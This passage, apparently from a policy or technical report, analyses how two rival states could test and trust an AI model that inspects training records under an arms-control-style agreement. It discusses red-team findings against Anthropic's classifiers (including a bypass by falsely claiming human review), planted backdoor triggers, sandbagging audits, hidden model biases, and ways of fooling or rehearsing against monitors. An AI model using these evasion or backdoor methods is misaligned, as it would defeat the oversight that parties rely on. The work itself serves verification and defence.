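When a patch changes ordinary code, such as the few lines that turn an answer into a message, engineers can read the change and mostly test that part. They need to repeat the full acceptance test if the patch changes the weights, because retraining the model to catch more violations of rule 3 alters numbers that it also uses for the other six rules. Ordinary patches can also go wrong. In 2019 the Huawei centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line networks, and Huawei's fix introduced another major fault into the same product.

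A new rule also calls for a full test. If A and B add rule 8, the model will judge rules 1 to 7 under different instructions, and its verdicts on them may change. The most that one inspection can leak rises from 3.17 bits to 3.32, counting "not finished" as a possible message. Rewording an existing rule also changes the instructions, so even a small clarification calls for a new test.

New hardware can change verdicts by rounding numbers differently, and it can introduce new black boxes. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, the company began replacing its American components. The Oversight Board expected the centre to need more effort and skill to analyse the new hardware, which might limit how many products it could examine. A and B could face this problem from the start, because American export controls restrict which AI chips China can buy. They may have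 to run the inspector on an older chip that both can get, a choice Kouzes and colleagues would favour.

If A adopts a new training method or log format, the fingerprint won't change, but the inspector will be reading records unlike any in the acceptance test. B can't see the records, so the agreement should require A to declare such changes, and the inspector could report an unfamiliar format as "not finished".

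A and B should also run the same version of the inspector at both sites, since otherwise each side has to test both versions. In 2019 the Huawei centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four British operators, which multiplied its work.

If a full test takes three months and patches arrive every month, B will never finish testing the current version. The sides could bundle changes into one update a year and keep using the old version until both have accepted the new one. This fails when somebody finds a disqualifying flaw in the version in use. Leaving it running helps whoever can exploit the flaw, installing an untested patch gives the patch's author the last access to the inspector, and suspending inspections helps whichever side is cheating. A and B could agree in advance to fall back on fixed programs for the rules that simple arithmetic can check, such as the computation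 threshold. Both sides could read every line of these programs, but the programs would miss A's two linked training runs.

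## What query-only and white-box testing can each find

If the fingerprints match, B knows that it has the right inspector. The flaws B can find in it depend on B's level of access. This ranges from query-only access, where B may only send in made-up records and read the verdicts, to white-box access, where B holds the weights and can run, dissect and retrain the model in its own facilities.

If A and B train the model together, both have the weights. But they might prefer to build the inspector on a model that A already owns and will not share, or either side might worry that the other would use white-box access to learn how to cheat. B then needs to know what its tests could miss with less access.

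Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors lose a great deal when they can only query a system, as was usually the case in outside audits of commercial AI. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors test whatever occurs to them, and a developer who knows the tests can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can show that there isn't one. Google had claimed the opposite in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

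*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes query-only access as typical of current third-party evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Query access carries less risk than deeper access, and the results show how the system would behave in practice. The last point matters a lot to A and B, because the inspector has clearly missed a violation if it clears a record that breaks rule 3, whereas engineers could argue for months about an odd pattern in the weights.

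There are several levels between the two extremes. Each adds roughly the following to the level above it in the table.

| Access | Misses and false alarms | Leaks | Hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Errors on the kinds of record that testers think of | Leaks through the verdict or its timing, for secrets that testers think to vary | Almost none, except by luck |
| Scores or reasoning | Near misses, and clues to the cause | Small shifts that do not yet change the verdict | Weaknesses that testers can approach by degrees |
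| Permission to retrain | Abilities that the model has but does not use | Little | Some deliberate blind spots |
| Full weights | Worst cases that nobody would think to type | Whether the model registers a secret at all | Many simple triggers |
| Training data and records | Gaps in what the model learned | Examples that taught it to leak | Triggers planted through wrong labels |

Researchers do not agree on names for the levels of access between query-only and white-box. Casper and colleagues count retraining as a form of white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists it under "grey-box". A and B should therefore write down what each side may do rather than rely on the labels.

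### Queries only

With queries, B can measure ordinary errors well by writing thousands of fake records, having the agreed checker label them, and counting the inspector's misses and false alarms for each rule. A can look for leaks by writing pairs of records that differ only in a secret, such as whether a run trains a model for submarine warfare or for civilian shipping. If the verdict or the response time differs, the inspector leaks. But A will only catch leaks of secrets that it thinks to vary, and it won't catch a leak that needs a trigger.

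Queries have almost no chance of finding a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible sequences, and B would need about 200,000 years to try them all at a million per second. *Expanding External Access* makes the same point about tests for dangerous abilities. Sampling cannot efficiently cover the possible inputs, so the results depend on which techniques the evaluator uses.

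B should ask to query the bare language model inside the inspector, because some of the best methods for finding hidden behaviour need free text. The finished inspector can return only one of its few agreed messages, while the model can write anything. Researchers use "black-box" for testing either one. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) applies the term to any method that only puts text in and takes text out, including having the model write the user's half of a conversation.

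### Scores and reasoning

Suppose the inspector's model calculates a probability that a record breaks rule 3 and reports a violation above 50%. B rewords a violating record three times, and the probabilities come out at 97%, 80% and 55%. If B sees only verdicts, it gets "violation of rule 3" each time and can't tell that the last rewording nearly worked. With scores, B could see this and build on that rewording. A can also use scores to spot a secret that shifts the probability from 12% to 19%. That shift wouldn't change the verdict on this record, but it might on a borderline one.

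Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which spot attempts to jailbreak its models, are quite like the inspector, and outsiders have already tested them. Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attack them. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received early prototypes, versions of the models with no protection and with full protection, details of the design, lists of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' real-time scores. They found a jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of fixing the single flaw, as it normally would. They also found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the material could bypass the classifiers entirely. A could try the same trick by writing in its training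 log that the joint inspectors had cleared the run.

Anthropic concluded that deeper access made the testers more effective and that the scores let them refine their attacks. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credits the in-depth access it had from both Anthropic and OpenAI, including tools and safeguard details that neither company had published. OpenAI published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day as Anthropic, and NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI, says the work led to concrete security improvements. All of these claims come from partners in a voluntary project who have some reason to be pleased with it. Anthropic does not compare its testers with a team that had only queries, so we don't know how many of the weaknesses such a team would have found.

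The unprotected versions would also help B find out why the inspector cleared a violating record. The model may have misjudged the record, or the surrounding code may never have shown the model the relevant part. Casper and colleagues say query-only auditors cannot tell which happened, because they see only the combined result.

Scores help much less in finding a planted trigger. If the trigger is an exact phrase, the probability may not change until the whole phrase is in place, so B can't use the scores to tell whether a partial guess is close.

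B may also be able to read the reasoning the model writes before its verdict. This can explain ordinary mistakes by showing, for example, that the model treats any gap in the log as a pause. It is weaker evidence about deliberate mistakes because, as Casper and colleagues point out, the reasons language models give for their answers tend not to match how they reached them.

### Permission to retrain

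A little extra training can bring out abilities that some models don't normally show. B could do this training on a scratch copy, or A could keep the weights and let B submit training examples through an interface, as OpenAI has done for customers of one of its models.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well retraining reveals deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging". One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the input. The other three were harmless, but the team had given them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

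At first the second team could query the models and run simple detectors on their activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, but could not retrain them. After 160 person-hours, it had judged one of the five models correctly. It had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain, it caught the sandbagger it had missed. It was then right about two of the five, the same score it would have got by flagging every model.

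Retraining on a single correct worked example brought both sandbaggers back to full performance. But it also improved some of the harmless models, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging. The example also had to come from the test on which the model was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models (including a practice round) and one team of testers are too few to estimate detection rates. They add that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

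The inspector's equivalent of sandbagging is a trained inability to recognise one way of breaking rule 3. If B finds such a blind spot, it can retrain a scratch copy of the inspector on one correctly judged record of that kind. If the copy then recognises the whole class, the ability was probably there all along. This suggests that A hid the ability deliberately but doesn't prove it. B doesn't need proof, because the agreed list of flaws doesn't depend on A's intent. The harder problem is that B must already suspect the right kind of violation to choose the example. Retraining also does little against a trigger that switches off an otherwise good inspector, because there is no missing ability to restore.

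The accusations against harmless models should worry both sides. They do little harm in a research exercise, but if B wrongly accused A of sabotage three times, the agreement might collapse.

### Full weights

With the weights, B can compute how small changes to each word of a violating record would shift the verdict, then pursue the most promising changes instead of guessing. According to Casper and colleagues, attacks found this way often look like gibberish that no human tester would type. B can also look for the worst case by changing the model's activations directly, without first finding a text that would produce the change. Some failures are easier to find this way.

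With the weights, A can look for leaks by running thousands of records through the model and training a simple program to guess the secret from the activations. Casper and colleagues suggest a similar check for models that flatter users' political views: if no program can tell from the activations which side the user is on, the model is unlikely to be pandering. Likewise, if no program can tell from the activations whether a record concerns submarine warfare or shipping, the verdict is unlikely to depend on the difference. But if a model is good enough to judge training records, its activations will probably show what they are about, and A would then have to work out whether that affects the verdict.

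Access to a model's weights does not guarantee better results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for finding hidden behaviour in 56 models they had trained from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours that it would not readily admit to, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

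With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied prompts and had the target complete them as raw text, so it needed no access to the weights. Tools that read or changed the activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but did not help on the others. One of these tools, which tried to push the models towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat.

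The planted behaviour closest to B's fears was a bias towards Anthropic's researchers. The model gave them only positive feedback and treated everybody else normally. Plain chat rarely found the bias, and none of the activation tools helped. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. B could try this tool on the bare model, but not on a finished inspector that can only output the name of a rule.

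These results don't show that B can do without the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often left good tools unused or followed false leads from noisy ones, and a state's best engineers should do better. All 56 models also had something to find, so the benchmark could not measure false accusations. Sheshadri and colleagues recount an earlier game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), in which three of four teams of human investigators found a model's hidden objective. That game had no harmless decoys like those that defeated the British team.

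These experiments mostly concern behaviour that shows up in many ordinary conversations. TrojAI, an American government research programme, spent years on a different problem: triggers, the inputs that set off a model's hidden behaviour. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) settles on two methods, both of which use the model's internals. One looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger. The programme also found that models were growing faster than the defences, which made detection harder in the largest ones.

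*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows roughly how far inversion can go in fairly small language models, with seven to nine billion weights. Kaneko planted triggers that fired only when all of a set of phrases appeared in the input, then used inversion to find likely triggers and trained a second model to recognise them. For one or two phrases, this took no more examples than a defender who knew the true answers would have needed, and for three to eight it took about three times as many. At nine phrases some attempts failed within 10,000 examples, and at ten most did. Kaneko's method was given the output to look for, a fixed phrase that revealed when the trigger had fired. B is looking for "no violation" on a record that breaks a rule, which could also be an ordinary miss.

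### Training data and records

A would most naturally plant a trigger through the training data. It could slip in 1,000 records that break rule 3, each containing the trigger and labelled "no violation". Kaneko proved that B can reconstruct any trigger planted only through labels, provided that B has the weights and as many labelled examples as A used. The inspector learned the trigger by training on A's examples, so B can learn it by training a model on its own. A trigger too complicated for B to learn from examples would also have been too complicated for the inspector to learn from A's. If the planted trigger fails on at most 5% of triggered records and fires on at most 5% of others, B's version will be wrong on at most 5% of records.

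In Kaneko's experiments, one trigger depended on a single number at a secret position in a list of 16. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the four tampered models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the reconstructions with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than chance. Triggers based on sentence structure and writing style, taken from earlier research, showed the same pattern. The paper is a new single-author preprint, but its proof is simple and doesn't depend on the size of the model.

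B will have trouble getting triggered records, because holding the weights does not provide any and A can make them rare. But if A planted the trigger through the training data, that data contains examples. B could have the agreed checker relabel every training record and look at those where the labels disagree. This would reveal every planted label for the computation threshold, which the checker can settle by arithmetic. For the duty to pause and test, honest checkers will disagree on some records. If they dispute 2% of 300,000 records, A's 1,000 planted records could be hard to pick out among 6,000 others.

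B would also want the training recipe, meaning settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The TrojAI researchers found that many detectors worked well across different model designs and data sources but were extremely sensitive to these settings, so a detector that B had tuned on models trained differently could easily be useless. With the recipe, B could train its own reference inspectors, some clean and some with planted triggers, and check that its detectors can tell them apart. Each one requires a training run, so B is unlikely to make many.

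Records also help B find ordinary flaws. If the training data contains no run split in two to stay under the rule 3 threshold, B knows to query the inspector about such runs. Casper and colleagues add that documents can reveal shortcuts taken during development, and that outside testers can use the developer's own test results to decide where to focus.

All this assumes that A planted the trigger through labels. A could also edit the weights after training or interfere with the random numbers that training uses.

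### Triggers that no tester can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient tester can find certain triggers. An efficient tester is one whose running time grows only moderately as the problem gets larger, which rules out trying every possible key. The proofs apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, as the inspector does.

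The result for query-only testers covers any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which secure websites and software updates also depend on. Under this assumption, somebody can plant a trigger so that no efficient tester can find a single input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original, even if the tester can query both. A tester who obtains some triggered inputs still can't make new ones. So if B can only query the inspector, it may catch a carelessly planted trigger, but finding none doesn't show that none exist.

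Their result for testers who have the weights is much narrower. It covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, a single stage of calculation between input and output. The planter runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient tester can then tell the tampered network from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on closely related problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other proof assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points that somebody has hidden in a network of randomly linked points.

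*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to some networks with many layers. The result requires that the first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input, that later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and that inputs are made of whole numbers. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one with almost the same output. In an inspector, that could make a violating record look like an innocent one.

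Here even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester tell the tampered network from a clean one. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), while the owner's advantage in finding such pairs of inputs grows roughly as 2^(n/m). For n = 10,000 and m = 100, these come to 0.1 and 2¹⁰⁰, before smaller correction factors. Clean networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The planter has added almost nothing that a tester could detect, but knows where one of these weaknesses is.

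None of these weight-level results covers a large language model trained in the usual way. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension that applies to some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use and requires even clean models to contain deliberately scrambled code. Kaneko describes another approach, by Draguns and colleagues (2024), which writes a cryptographic lock directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Draguns and colleagues claim that testers can't set off the backdoor, but testers might still notice something odd in the weights. An undetectable trigger may also be of little use to its owner. Bogdanov and colleagues note that, for one of the 2022 designs, someone without the key can produce stronger attacks than someone with it.

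On current evidence, having the full weights would help B a lot but wouldn't let it rule out a trigger. A can hide a trigger from a query-only tester using only standard cryptography, but nobody has yet shown a practical way to hide one from a tester with the weights in a model of this kind. B can't be sure that A's intelligence services haven't found a way.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

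If A and B can't be sure of finding a trigger, they can try to stop anyone planting it or to make it useless. The easiest place to start is with the random numbers used in training, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest several parties generate together. A and B can do this with hash commitments, as they would to choose the seed for an inspection. They would still have to confirm that the training run used those numbers. Cryptographic proofs could show this in principle, but producing them takes considerably more computation than the training.

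Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that you can sometimes remove a trigger without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Suppose a program adds numbers (with totals that wrap round, as on a clock) but gives wrong answers on an unknown 15% of inputs. To add x and y, you can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two results. The u cancels out. Each of the three questions is random, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If you do this 100 times with different values of u, the most common answer will be right about 99% of the time. Whoever planted the errors can't exploit them, because they don't control which questions the program gets.

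The same idea gives provable protection for some machine-learning models using only queries. But it works only if the true answers have a known simple structure, such as being close to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the planter has no influence over them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every kind of data. For an inspector, the computation in a training run is a sum, so the method might protect that part of rule 3, though a few lines of ordinary code could do the same job. Nobody knows a simple formula for the duty to pause and test, so the method does not apply there.

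Another approach is to have a separate program reword every record and put its contents in a standard order before the inspector's model reads it, which would break up a trigger phrase. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed a version of this that adds random noise, and found that it works only if the defender knows roughly how large the planter's changes are. A planter who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a trigger that survives it. Rewording must also preserve some true facts in A's records, so a trigger that is an unusual but genuine batch size will reach the model intact.

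The sides could also retrain the finished model to try to overwrite anything hidden in it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for sandbagging, which they found much easier to remove than to detect. It is less promising for triggers, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a signature-type trigger can survive further training. Retraining also brings back the last-access problem, so A and B would have to do it together, with agreed examples and jointly chosen random numbers, and then restart the acceptance test.

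## What testing gives away, and how to limit it

A wants B to test the inspector thoroughly enough to accept it. But the inspector will later read B's records too, so B could cheat by exploiting any flaw that it finds in its acceptance test and doesn't report.

### Does testing teach B to cheat?

The worry rests on four claims:

1. A thorough test teaches B ways to hide violations from the copy it tests.
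2. B can keep these methods to itself.
3. The methods also work on the inspector that later reads B's records.
4. B can use them in a real violation without something else giving it away.

If all four are true, then the better B's test is, the less A can trust a "no violation" verdict on B.

Testing the inspector clearly teaches a party how to evade it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) counts the details of safety measures among the things an AI developer has reason to hide, because people who know them can get round them more easily. But B knows the wording of the seven rules, so even if testing were banned, it could train its own imitation of the inspector and practise on that.

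B can also keep its methods secret, since nobody can prove that a state has disclosed everything its engineers know. B's main reason to report a flaw is that A's engineers may have found it too.

Whether a method still works later depends on how much the installed inspector differs from the one B tested. If the two inspectors' files have the same fingerprint, the method will work about as well as it did in the test.

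If A and B retrain the inspector after the test, some methods of fooling it will stop working. Suppose B has kept twenty, and each has an independent 10% chance of still working. There is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one still works, but B doesn't know which. B will probably get caught if it uses only one method, but probably not if it can put all twenty into the same record. However, a retrained inspector needs a new acceptance test, and B would learn from that test which methods still work.

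The sides could instead keep the same model and change a setting that B doesn't know. Suppose the inspector reports a violation when its estimated probability of one exceeds a threshold, and the sides draw that threshold at random between 20% and 50% after the test. A rewording that lowers the probability to 45% then gets through only one time in six. A rewording that lowers it to 10% always gets through, as does a hidden trigger that lowers it to nearly zero. A secret threshold therefore usually stops methods that barely work, but B will look for better ones.

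Hiding a real violation is also harder than getting a fake record past the inspector. B must either forge the records of a real training run or shape the run to suit its method of fooling the inspector, and both require people who might talk. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. A whistleblower could still report a violation that the inspector missed. But if A and B use the same inspector to analyse the data from the chips, taps and sensors, one method of fooling it could defeat all three checks.

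The case against testing is therefore strongest when B keeps an exact copy of the installed inspector and can rehearse on it. A would gain more by preventing rehearsal than by weakening the test.

### Hidden or open designs

Scher and Thiergart's proposal for monitoring deployed models would make rehearsal impossible. Country X writes a classifier that country Y must run on its models' inputs and outputs. Y cannot see how the classifier works or what its results are. Y can verify only that the classifier sends back very little information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". Scher and Thiergart compare hiding the classifier to hiding proprietary code, which they consider a standard problem. They think the classifier could cost less than a tenth as much to run as the models it monitors.

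This is a good arrangement for X. Y has nothing to practise on and no chance to plant a trigger, since X built the classifier alone. But Y faces a serious risk of leaks. If the classifier judges a million items a day and sends a verdict on each, up to a million bits leave Y every day, which is 125 kilobytes or roughly 20,000 words of plain text. Y can't see the verdicts, so it wouldn't notice if they encoded other information. One verdict per day would cut this to one bit, but X would still choose which question the bit answers. Y also couldn't tell an accidental false alarm from one that X had arranged.

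The arms-control rule against "black boxes", parts that one side doesn't fully understand, is meant to prevent this. Cryptographers have a similar principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in the nineteenth century that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A side that relies on a secret design may lose it to a spy and never find out.

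But the principle suits ciphers better than AI inspectors. Good ciphers have survived decades of attack by people who knew exactly how they worked, and no language model has a comparable record. If A and B open the inspector completely, they must expect both sides to find ways around it.

Baker and colleagues lean towards sharing some details of the design and keeping others confidential. They note that openness lets each side attack the design and come to trust it, but also helps cheats, especially if there isn't time to make the design airtight. Under their mixed approach, a cheat would have to worry about both known and unknown checks, but they don't say which details to withhold.

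To protect its secrets, A, the inspected side, needs to see anything that affects what the inspector asks about its records or what the inspector sends out, because a leak could be hidden there. B could more safely keep secret which records get a closer look, provided that the number is fixed and the inspector asks the same questions about each. Even then, B could choose records on a subject that interests its spies, so it would be safer to pick most of the records at random.

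### Designs in between

One compromise is to let each side test inspectors trained in the same way as the installed one. In a building that both guard, A and B could train ten inspectors with the same recipe, using different random numbers and a different selection of examples for each. They would then draw lots to choose which one to install. Each side would take home copies of the other nine for white-box testing, but neither would keep a copy of the installed one.

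Tests on the nine siblings would show how often this recipe produces misses and could reveal triggers planted through the shared training data. They couldn't reveal tampering with the tenth inspector alone, but drawing lots deters that, as in the Los Alamos procedure.

A sibling similar enough to the installed inspector for useful testing is also useful for practising evasion. If B finds a method that fools all nine siblings, Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimated 10/11 chance, or 91%, that it will fool the tenth. For a method that fools only one of the nine, the estimate is 2/11, or 18%. Testing on siblings therefore protects A from tricks that exploit the quirks of one model, such as many strings of gibberish, but not from blind spots common to models made with the same recipe. There may be many such blind spots, because language models share many of their errors.

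A and B could also vary the instructions at random. Suppose they approve twenty wordings. For each record, the machine draws three and reports a violation if any of them produces one. If B's method works under fifteen of the twenty wordings, a violating record gets through 40% of the time (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18), and a violation that appears in 50 records will almost certainly be caught. Both sides know all twenty wordings, so the design hides nothing from either. But it triples the computation and could triple the false alarms. It also doesn't protect against a method that works under every wording, which B can search for in private.

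The most restrictive option is a supervised room where B tests the real inspector and only agreed answers leave, such as whether B found a disqualifying flaw in each rule. Human testers would remember more than those answers. For human auditors in general, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the intermediate results they see, perhaps even by physically isolating volunteers. B could instead send in an AI agent that attacks the inspector for weeks, learning from each attempt, and have the operators erase its memory afterwards. A doesn't need to know how good the agent is, as long as only the agreed answers get out.

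The number of answers B gets also matters. If exactly one of B's 1,024 candidate methods works, B can find it with ten yes-or-no answers by testing half of the remaining candidates each time. With three answers, B can only narrow the list to 128. The sides should therefore allow B few sessions but plenty of time in each. Limiting the answers makes flaws harder to fix, because A would learn that the inspector fails on rule 3 but not how.

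### The tester's secrets

The test room also exposes B, because B has to bring its test cases to a machine that A might be able to watch. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to hide and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. They have a privacy problem if these overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if the evaluator also wants to hide something the owner needs (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). For example, B might need the inspector's weights to find a flaw, while A might need B's failing record to confirm it.

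Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons why evaluators keep their tests private. If test questions get into a model's training data, its later scores are weak evidence of how it handles new questions. If developers know how an evaluator measures success, they may build the model to do well on that measure. Some tests also contain dangerous information, such as material about cyberattacks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer could train a model to hide its abilities, or to behave safely, only on known tests.

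Rival states risk even more by testing. B's test cases show which kinds of cheating it has thought of, and A may conclude that it can safely use the others. Worse, if one of B's fake records closely resembles a secret training run at A's laboratory, A will suspect that B has a spy there.

If B has the inspector's weights, it can run all its tests on its own computers, where A can't see them. The more A hides the inspector from B, the more test cases B has to run where A might see them. Secure enclaves could let A hide the inspector and B hide its tests.

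### How a secure enclave works

An enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The enclave gives its users what *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls privacy and veracity. For privacy, the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The computer's owner can't read the data even by examining the memory directly. For veracity, the chip signs a hash of all the software running in the enclave, a step called attestation. Users can check the hash before they send any data. They also supply a random number for the chip to include in what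 it signs, so that nobody can reuse an old signature.

Trask and colleagues want anyone to be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. Huawei's reviewers usually could not get such a match. The software must also have no way to send data out, because an enclave will protect even a program that copies everything to its author.

This protects a user from the computer's owner, but A and B need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the extra step with the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The two people agree on a short program that compares two numbers, announces which is larger and erases everything. After checking that the enclave is running this program, each person enters the amount of their wealth.

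An AI test is more complicated because the code may contain secrets. The method treats any secret program as a series of small, ordinary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. Each side can black out the sensitive parts of its code, while a checking tool confirms that these parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The other side can then approve code it can't fully read. Hidden code might still pass on information through the results or how long it takes to run.

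The parties could also approve several versions of a program. Microsoft already runs language models in enclaves under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A similar policy could cover the twenty wordings that A and B draw from.

### The double-blind pilots

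On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced two evaluations that used this method on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model in Google's Gemini family. Trask and colleagues believe these were the first evaluations of a model of this class to keep both one organisation's proprietary weights and another's private test questions secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, ran one evaluation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that handles the submission and approval of code.

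| Party | What it brought | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights and the code that runs it | The test prompts and the model's responses |
| AVERI | Unused prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks | The weights and some of the code |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context | The weights |

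Google Cloud provided the machine, which had an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip. The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code.
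2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks for the signed hash of the enclave's software and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange fake versions of the model or the prompts to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its real code, with secret parts blacked out if necessary, and its private material.
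6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they have chosen.

Only AVERI decrypted and graded the responses in its evaluation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. Nobody published a safety score for Gemini, so the public learned only about the method.

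Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues' technical report supports a weaker claim. The team couldn't run the model using only open-source components, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders can't reproduce individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build needs a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report. A dishonest Google would therefore have had several ways to try to get the prompts. That risk may be acceptable when a company tests its model with partners it chose, but B couldn't accept it if A were in Google's position.

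The pilot also did not try to hide the model's weaknesses from the evaluator. AVERI saw the model's responses, as it needed to. If B tested the inspector in the same way, B would learn which violating records got through and could use them later. A and B could instead run the tests inside the enclave and use the seventh step to release only an agreed answer for each rule.

The earlier pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, in 2024, used public stand-ins for the secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old open model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential tests. The researcher running the test could see the model's whole architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*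 acknowledges that the pilot fell short of its main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets.

In the 2024 trial, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call, and only 71 seconds of that went to moving the files and running the code. In 2026, Trask and colleagues again found that legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck, and cited an estimate that the enclave slows computation by less than 5%. Rivals would review each other's code far more suspiciously. The technique also has yet to work at scale. The 2026 pilot used a single AI chip, while the largest models need many, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about a model.

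Governments have shown some interest in the method. In March 2026 the American centre CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations where the data, models or tests must stay confidential, including for national security, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement is not a plan to use enclaves with a rival.

### Why rivals may not trust an enclave

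According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them, the chip's secret numbers don't leak, and the maker doesn't mishandle its certification keys. Users also have to trust the maker's closed software in the lowest layers of the chip. Trask and colleagues argue that because this software is the same for every customer, whoever operates the machine can't use it to target one of them. This helps against a dishonest cloud company, but much less against a government that could order the chip maker to certify a false key for one machine.

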